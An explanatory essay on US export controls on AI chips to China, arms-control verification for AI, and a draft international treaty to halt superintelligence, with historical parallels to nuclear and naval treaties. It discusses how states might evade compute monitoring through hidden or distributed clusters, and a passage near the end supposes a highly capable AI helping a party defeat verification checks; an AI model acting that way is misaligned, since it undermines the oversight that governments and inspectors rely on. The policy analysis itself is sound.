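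Washington can also restrict the foreign companies, because US export law covers many products made abroad with American technology. It has much less control over ideas and software, since a published method can cross a border in seconds. Chips are easier to control because companies have to make, sell and ship them, and buyers need new ones every few years to keep up. Those controls are still imperfect, since smugglers can move chips easily and customers on other continents can use them over the internet.

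### What Chinese companies can still get

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to limit China's ability to buy such chips and to make those critical for military advantage. Chinese companies responded by renting the best chips, which they could not buy but could apparently pay to use in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes the bureau's earlier advice that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the seller shipped nothing to the user.

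On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule to end this practice, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so each one counts for 16,000 units and 750 chips reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

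The rule also applies after the sale. A data centre that later takes on Chinese customers above the limit needs permission, and one that already serves them must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI.

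The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. It now claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

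In December 2025 Trump agreed to a separate arrangement for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, that let approved Chinese companies buy it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers. Washington approved ten buyers, but Beijing let few chips in. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that the first significant deliveries came in August, under Chinese import licences granted case by case.

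On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had stepped down the week before, partly because of his personal ties to an executive of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

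| What a Chinese company might want | US rules at the end of November 2026 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| To buy Nvidia's newest chips | Washington has approved no sales | Some arrive through smugglers |
| To buy the H200 | Possible with a licence | Nvidia has stopped shipping, and Beijing had admitted few |
| To rent up to about 750 H100s abroad | The new limit does not apply | Too few to train a leading model |
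| To rent more than that | The data centre's supplier or owner needs a licence | Lenders and data centres are reconsidering deals |

### How much the controls have slowed China

Chinese AI companies are short of computing power. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. In November, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read so that it could use more chips for training. Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest model in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

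American policy did not cause all of this. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld permission to import them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That is nearly as many as Huawei planned to make of its latest chip all year. Some rationing also follows from high demand after a popular launch. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model, and a company with plenty of Nvidia chips might have done the same.

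Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Several large computing clusters in China run on smuggled hardware, including chips from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell generation, according to Hindustan Times. Its sources also say that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, arranged for billions of dollars' worth of top Nvidia chips to reach China. At roughly $40,000 each, one billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips, more than thirty times the number that now requires a licence. But people in the Chinese industry say the smuggled clusters fall far short of what they need for training, and nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips.

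Renting computing power mattered more. In October the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If the new rule removed all of that, and China's computing power doubled every year, the loss would set China back about seven months. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because some companies will find other data centres to rent. They are already looking for ones in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious link to China.

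Restrictions on chipmaking machines work differently, because they slow the growth of China's computing power. If they stretched its doubling time from 12 months to 18, after three years China would have four times its present amount instead of eight, and the gap would keep widening. These restrictions may therefore matter more than the rule on renting, though they get less attention.

### Whether the delay makes AGI safer

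Supporters of export controls say that delaying rivals gives the United States time to make AI safe and something to bargain with. A country that is well ahead can spend months testing a model without losing its lead. The race model of Abraham and colleagues offers some support for this. In their example, either of two evenly matched countries can raise its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent by accelerating while the other holds back.

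Suppose that a country's chance equals its share of the two countries' combined effort, and that controls leave the United States with four times China's effort when neither accelerates. Accelerating multiplies a country's effort by 7/3, the factor that gives the 70 per cent chance in the even race. Accelerating alone would then raise the United States' chance only from 80 to 90 per cent, and China's from 20 to 37. Both gains are smaller than in the even race, so a smaller shared danger would be enough to make restraint stable. However, the lead helps only if the American companies use it for testing, and the export rules do not require them to.

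In Fearon's model, however, controls that widen the American lead make China the declining state and give it more reason to attack before it falls further behind. The same policy could therefore make the race calmer but an attack more likely. If China were rising instead, slowing it down would reduce America's reason to attack. The case for controls therefore depends partly on which country would otherwise pull ahead, and people who favour controls because China is catching up can't also assume that the American lead is secure.

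A government can use chips as a bargaining tool only if it is willing and able to sell them. Trump suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That is a small concession if China wants to keep up. Members of Congress are considering a law that would let them block individual licences, so a president might not be able to keep a promise to sell. When a reporter asked whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced chips, a foreign ministry spokesman said only that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

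China can retaliate as well. The November rule came three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. American industry needs these minerals, some of them for making chips.

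The other major objection is that controls push China to build its own chips. Huang argued for years that China should stay dependent on American technology, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The H200 sales were a fair test of this idea, and the result counted against it. China largely refused to take delivery of the chips, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University observed in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). In 2015, seven years before the controls, Beijing had already set targets for making its own chips.

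Chinese companies wanted the American chips, so cutting them off gives them a reason to help Huawei improve. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei hardware. But China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times. The analyst Rui Ma thinks the pressure could speed China up but does not expect quick results. If AGI arrives within a few years, the controls probably hurt China more than they help it, but if it takes 15 or 30, they may have helped to create a Chinese chip industry that makes them useless.

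### Why arms control is hard for AI

Export controls can be imposed without China's agreement, but they do not limit what the United States builds. An agreement limiting both countries would need verification, a way for each to check that the other complies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine whether this is possible.

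Two features of a technology affect whether states can verify limits on it. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A warship looks different from a ferry, so a rival can count warships from a distance. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much an inspector would learn by accident. A reactor can serve a civilian or a military programme, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But a nuclear power plant is fairly isolated, and states could accept inspections because an inspector there learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

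An arms control agreement on AI would be hard to verify. Software that plans deliveries for a shop can also plan them for an army, and the two uses look the same from outside. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the algorithms, the training data and how each side uses them, which would reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses unrelated to the inspection. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases like this, where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose more than a government could accept. They expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone too. For example, a cargo ship that steers itself could carry missiles and no crew and still look like a cargo ship.

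Under some treaty proposals, inspectors would count chips instead of examining software. This would limit how much AI a country could build but would not show what it used the AI for.

### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when governments sign an agreement in a field like this anyway. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins for anything but peaceful purposes, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

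The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

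The first obstacle to controlling biological weapons was distinguishing civilian from military use, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The second arose when governments later tried to add inspections, which they began negotiating in 1995. The United States rejected the proposed system in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing its biodefence work and its drug companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe predict a very similar problem for AI.

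A ban on military AI would be even harder to maintain. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because nuclear weapons already deterred attack and germs were of little use on a battlefield. The United States could therefore survive undetected Soviet cheating. But a country that secretly kept building AGI after its rival stopped might gain a lead the rival could never close.

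### What the cartel would do

Vaynman and Volpe think limits on AI itself will fail, so they propose making its military uses easier to recognise. An "AI cartel" of a few leading states and companies would set common standards for weapons that use AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or separate networks, and keep human-readable records of their decisions. Members would audit one another. They would also refuse to supply military AI to countries that did not adopt the standards, which would spread them beyond the group.

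The United States and the Soviet Union once made their missiles easier to recognise without meaning to. In the 1960s, their long-range missiles and space rockets stood at similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground because engineers designed them to carry heavy loads. Each country could then tell the other's missiles from its space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe think leading states would choose this kind of clarity for AI because visible strength deters rivals and clarity keeps open the option of limiting a particular weapon later.

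One weakness of the comparison is that a missile silo is visible whether or not its owner wants it to be, while a mark in software is there only if somebody adds it, so an unmarked system may still be military. Vaynman and Volpe answer that early commitments make later cheating harder, and that Iran's nuclear work was harder to hide because it had already accepted inspections. But they also think states will refuse that kind of inspection for AI. Their proposal looks more workable for missiles, ships and drones, where an auditor can examine a particular machine, than for a general model that designs weapons in a data centre.

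They also set four conditions for the cartel. Cheating must bring only a small advantage, the cheater must not be able to keep its lead secret for long, the rules must not force companies to reveal valuable secrets, and the first country to reach AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. These conditions exclude the large, sudden shift in power that makes war most likely in Fearon's model. The cartel could make an ordinary rivalry less tense, but it would help little if AGI is as decisive as the people racing for it believe.

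### CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments have run supplier clubs before. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) operated from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Members agreed on secret lists of restricted goods, any member could veto an exception, and each country policed its own companies.

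Members complied partly because they feared the Soviet Union and partly because they needed the United States. An American law of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and later the members' companies wanted American technology and customers. Even so, Washington could not hold members to a stricter embargo against China than against the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and others soon followed.

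The most famous breach came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controls. The export papers described the machines as a simpler model. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom at the end of 1985, but Japanese officials at first found nothing wrong. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track, although the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

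After the scandal broke in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from selling to the United States for three years, and Japan raised its penalties and hired more export inspectors. CoCom could not punish anyone, so the main deterrent was the threat of losing the American market.

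Like CoCom, the chip controls use allied suppliers against an outside rival and rely on companies to be honest about their customers. But Soviet engineers needed the milling machines in their own shipyard, whereas a Chinese laboratory can use a chip in Malaysia remotely, so the November rule makes suppliers look into their customers' customers. Washington also wrote the rule alone, while CoCom's lists had some legitimacy because its members agreed on them.

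The Nuclear Suppliers Group is closer to the proposed cartel because it included rivals from the start. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then met in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the commercial motive. A supplier that demanded inspections would lose sales to one that did not, so all of them gained from setting the same requirements. Preventing the spread of weapons became a larger part of the group's work later.

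The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus and has no penalties, and its members have bent its rules. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which still refused inspections at its military sites. China joined in 2004 and later sold Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an earlier deal covered them. Smugglers also evaded the group's controls. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had centrifuge parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which was not a member, and sent them through Dubai. Malaysia is one of the five countries that the United States now considers likely routes for chips to reach China.

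For most of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's first two decades, the United States also belonged to CoCom, so it was working with the Soviet Union to control nuclear exports while working with its allies to deny the Soviet Union computers. American chip controls therefore need not rule out a club that includes China. But the nuclear suppliers set rules for their customers, not for their own arsenals. An AI cartel would ask the United States and China to mark and audit their own weapons, which neither earlier club ever required of its members. A narrower club, in which both countries agreed not to sell dangerous AI systems to third parties without safeguards, would follow the precedent much more closely.

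### What AI companies would gain

Companies have joined restrictive schemes out of self-interest. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of timber firms that accept forestry rules because certified wood sells for more. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, 86 countries provide customs checks that no company could run by itself. AI companies might similarly join a cartel to win military contracts, avoid losing markets to rivals that had joined, or get government help with security.

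Fear of exclusion already affects companies that depend on American chips. Within days of the November rule, bankers were reconsidering whether to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to provide computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Nvidia had less at stake. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA, but Kress said that other customers were waiting and total revenue would not suffer. Obeying the rules costs Nvidia little while demand exceeds supply, but could become expensive if the AI boom slows.

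Chinese AI companies would have much weaker commercial reasons to join. They have no prospect of selling to the Pentagon, and American rules already deny them the best chips, so they would lose little by being excluded. Washington could change that by offering chips to companies that accept audits, but it would then be selling China the computing power that its export controls are meant to withhold.

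## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and its nuclear model

Unlike export controls and supplier clubs, a treaty could limit what the United States and China build for themselves. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft, and Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026.

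The draft would stop work towards superintelligence everywhere, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have. It draws on many arms control agreements, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that NPT members without nuclear weapons are not making any.

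### What the treaty would forbid

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its data. Running the finished model is called inference. Barnett (2026), one of the treaty's four drafters, writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. The treaty therefore concentrates on training, which it measures in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations.

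| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 Nvidia H100s, or equivalent | Must be registered and monitored |

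The treaty's limit on computing power for training new models is lower than what leading companies already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The treaty would therefore immediately end the development of larger general models, without waiting for one to prove dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they set the limit low to leave room for error.

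A developer who wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would each have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Self-driving cars, medical software and safety tests could get exemptions.

The treaty would also ban or control research on making general AI more capable or cheaper to train, designing faster AI chips, and spreading training across many sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

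### How long a hidden cluster would take

The draft treaty would let anyone keep sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without telling the authorities. It therefore works only if sixteen chips are too slow to be dangerous. The limit is far stricter than the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies, which starts at about 750 H100s.

An H100 performs at most 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, because they wait for data from memory and from each other. At 40 per cent of the peak, the largest unregistered cluster would perform

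16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

and would need 10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach the limit on new models. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume 50 per cent of peak and 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast and which the treaty counts in full. The limit on retraining an older model is ten times lower, so the same cluster could reach it in six months.

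Larger clusters would be much faster, but they are also easier to find. The drafters' timetable for locating them follows this pattern:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Within two years |
| 100 | 10 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 |

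Even on the drafters' faster assumptions, a cluster of 1,000 chips would need twelve days to finish a banned run, and inspectors should arrive on the tenth. Only the very largest clusters could finish before then, and intelligence agencies probably know where those are. But this timetable contradicts Article V of the treaty, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than sixteen chips. Two years looks more realistic for the smallest clusters, which the drafters admit will be hard to find.

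Smuggling makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone who secretly ran 1,000 of them, one per cent of the lower estimate, could reach the limit in a month.

Someone could also link many small clusters over the internet. Ten clusters of sixteen chips, costing about $5 million in total, would reach the limit in six months if the connections didn't slow them down. The treaty treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but it might go undetected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who objects that computing power for AI is "just distributed computing". He argues that governing it would therefore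 mean controlling all the world's networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best.

Barnett suggests capping the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the limit of sixteen, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection by the providers. Mueller's objection is too strong for today's leading models, which still need large numbers of specialised chips, but it would become more convincing if distributed training continued to improve. The treaty therefore bans research on distributed training.

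### A council of two

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. They could admit other members later. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

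The vetoes weaken one of the treaty's main safeguards. Any member country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council must approve the inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites. But a country relying on them would have to convince others with evidence it might not want to share.

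The technical body would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This part of the plan is fairly practical because few companies make advanced chips, although China has begun to build its own supply chain. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, is a diplomatic problem because Beijing claims the island. The drafters point out that Taiwan is also outside the NPT but allows IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

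Countries that stayed out of the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, though members could end that access too. The draft also allows members to use sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against anyone building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think outsiders matter because a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

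Nobody expects the two governments to sign all this at once. The draft describes a possible path in six stages:

1. The two presidents promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and publish limited figures.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, describe their most consequential AI systems to each other in confidence once a year, and announce large training runs in advance.
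3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect, with other countries joining.
5. Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and governments prepare for the effects on jobs and power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, if it has solved those problems.

The September 2026 incident channel belongs in the second stage, but Washington and Beijing agreed to it without the hardware declarations that come first. Those declarations would be useful even if no treaty followed, because each country now has to guess how many chips the other has.

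### Six ways to check

A country that joined would want to know whether the other members' registered data centres are being used as declared, and whether those members have any unregistered ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, all of which a country would have to get past in order to cheat.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
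|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Trusted devices compare the traffic between chips with what the owner declared | Needs new devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing from power use, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Needs sensors, tamper-proofing and a separate trusted cluster |
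| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in return for protection | Usable soon; depends on the loyalty of those involved |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon; depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Each country spies on the others | Already in use; outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that depend on people could therefore start first. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for months, so their layers could reveal a secret project on the scale of a leading AI company but were not designed to find seventeen chips in an office.

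Some of the technical work has advanced since then. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and measured its power draw ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, then taught a classifier to distinguish between training, inference and other computing. It was 97 per cent accurate, even for models it had not seen before. The researchers then tried four ways of making training look like inference. An improved classifier still caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the four.

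Training is harder to detect from the power use of a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection rules on five kinds of load that drew power much as training does but involved no training. Each rule labelled all five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. Inspectors can therefore use power readings to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation. If harmless work sets off the alarm often enough, a country caught training illegally can also dismiss the finding as another false alarm.

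Scher and colleagues expect robust checks built into chips to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors permanently inside data centres. Slow cables between chips could also help, because they let chips run a model but make it very hard to train one. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Turning chips off is a reliable check that works today, but it shuts down the existing AI services the treaty is supposed to protect.

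Better AI could undermine these methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that still work when a highly capable AI is helping a party cheat. The draft treaty also assumes that the models existing in August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence simply by running. If newer models can do useful AI research, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, and nobody knows how well they could do it.

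### Counting plutonium and counting computation

Under the NPT's bargain, the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them for the time being but promised to work towards disarmament. The others promised never to get any and accepted inspections, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The draft treaty would similarly let countries keep their chips if they accept monitoring.

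IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. They check the records of a plant, measure the nuclear material in it, and calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kilograms at the end, but inspectors measure only 107. The missing three kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken them. The agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. Cameras and seals help rule out theft between visits.

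This method is less reliable in a large plant. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. An audit of computing power would have the same weakness. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, a data centre with 10,000 H100s performs about 10²⁵ operations in a month. An error of ten per cent would be enough to hide a banned training run, as would an error of one per cent in a centre with 100,000 chips.

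Errors in counting computation are also harder to correct. Missing plutonium still exists, so inspectors may find it years later. A finished computation leaves only records, which the owner can falsify, and it produces a file that anyone can copy. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a country that had deleted every copy could not prove it.

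### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the fuel that Iraq had declared, and the amounts matched Iraq's records. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. They had also been developing centrifuges. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones the inspectors visited.

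The accounts were correct for everything Iraq had declared, but nobody was looking for what it had left out. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries report much more, including research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. Most NPT members have since accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can refuse it.

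The draft AI treaty applies this lesson by requiring a search for unregistered clusters from the first day. The search would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, informers and visits to places that use suspicious amounts of power, such as aluminium smelters. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric ovens. Unlike nuclear material, AI chips also leave no radioactive dust, so an inspector who arrived after they had been moved would find an empty room.

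The nuclear model also differs from the draft on the most important point, who gets inspected. The NPT exempts the strongest countries from the inspections it imposes on the rest, whereas the AI treaty would apply first of all to the United States and China. The agreements between Washington and Moscow are therefore better precedents. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's former missile factories, where they could weigh trucks and sometimes X-ray them. Under the START treaty of 1991, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

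Those treaties show that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at secret military sites. However, inspectors at the missile factories could stay outside the gates because a missile is too big to hide in a small van. Inspectors at a data centre would have to work inside, close to a company's most valuable secrets and perhaps an army's. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control for AI to fail for this reason.

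### When a member leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before this was due to take effect, froze its plutonium programme under a deal with the United States in 1994, and left the treaty in 2003 after the deal broke down. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had noticed the cheating within months, but North Korea kept its reactor and the plutonium, and sanctions did not stop it.

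Scher and colleagues try to stop countries from escaping the treaty's limits by withdrawing. A country would have to give a year's notice and use that year to hand over or disable its registered chips and chipmaking machines. After leaving, it would still face sanctions or attack if it worked towards superintelligence. These rules might restrain a country the size of North Korea, but it is hard to see who could enforce them if the United States or China left.

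A major power that openly broke the treaty could train AI in its existing data centres. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach the training limit in seven hours and a thousand times that limit in ten months. The sudden shift in power that makes war likely in Fearon's model would then be only months away. The drafters acknowledge this problem. If countries destroyed their chips and factories instead, a country that cheated might need a decade to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the AI services that run on those chips. Among other options, the draft mentions switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. These would shorten the period of danger, but each government would have to trust its rival not to use them in an ordinary trade dispute.

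### From battleships to better algorithms

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total weight of each navy's battleships. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of a limit set below what countries already had. The signatories scrapped dozens of large ships and built almost no new battleships for more than a decade, which saved them a great deal of money.

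The powers then competed to build other types of ship. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Cruisers of this size became the standard, and the navies raced to build them. The powers failed to agree on a cap in 1927 and set one in London in 1930. Japan soon laid down cruisers with smaller guns, which counted under a separate allowance, and later replaced the guns with eight-inch ones. The United States and Japan also converted unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Two of the Japanese conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

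A cap on FLOP would probably shift competition towards better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, and Barnett cites other estimates as high as a factor of 60. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

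If the factor is three, then about two years from now a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today could be trained within the treaty's limit. If it is 60, this would be possible in about seven months. The sixteen unregistered chips would also become more dangerous. With a factor of three, work that takes them five years now would take 20 months after one year of algorithmic progress, and about two months after three years. With a factor of 60, it would take one month after one year of progress.

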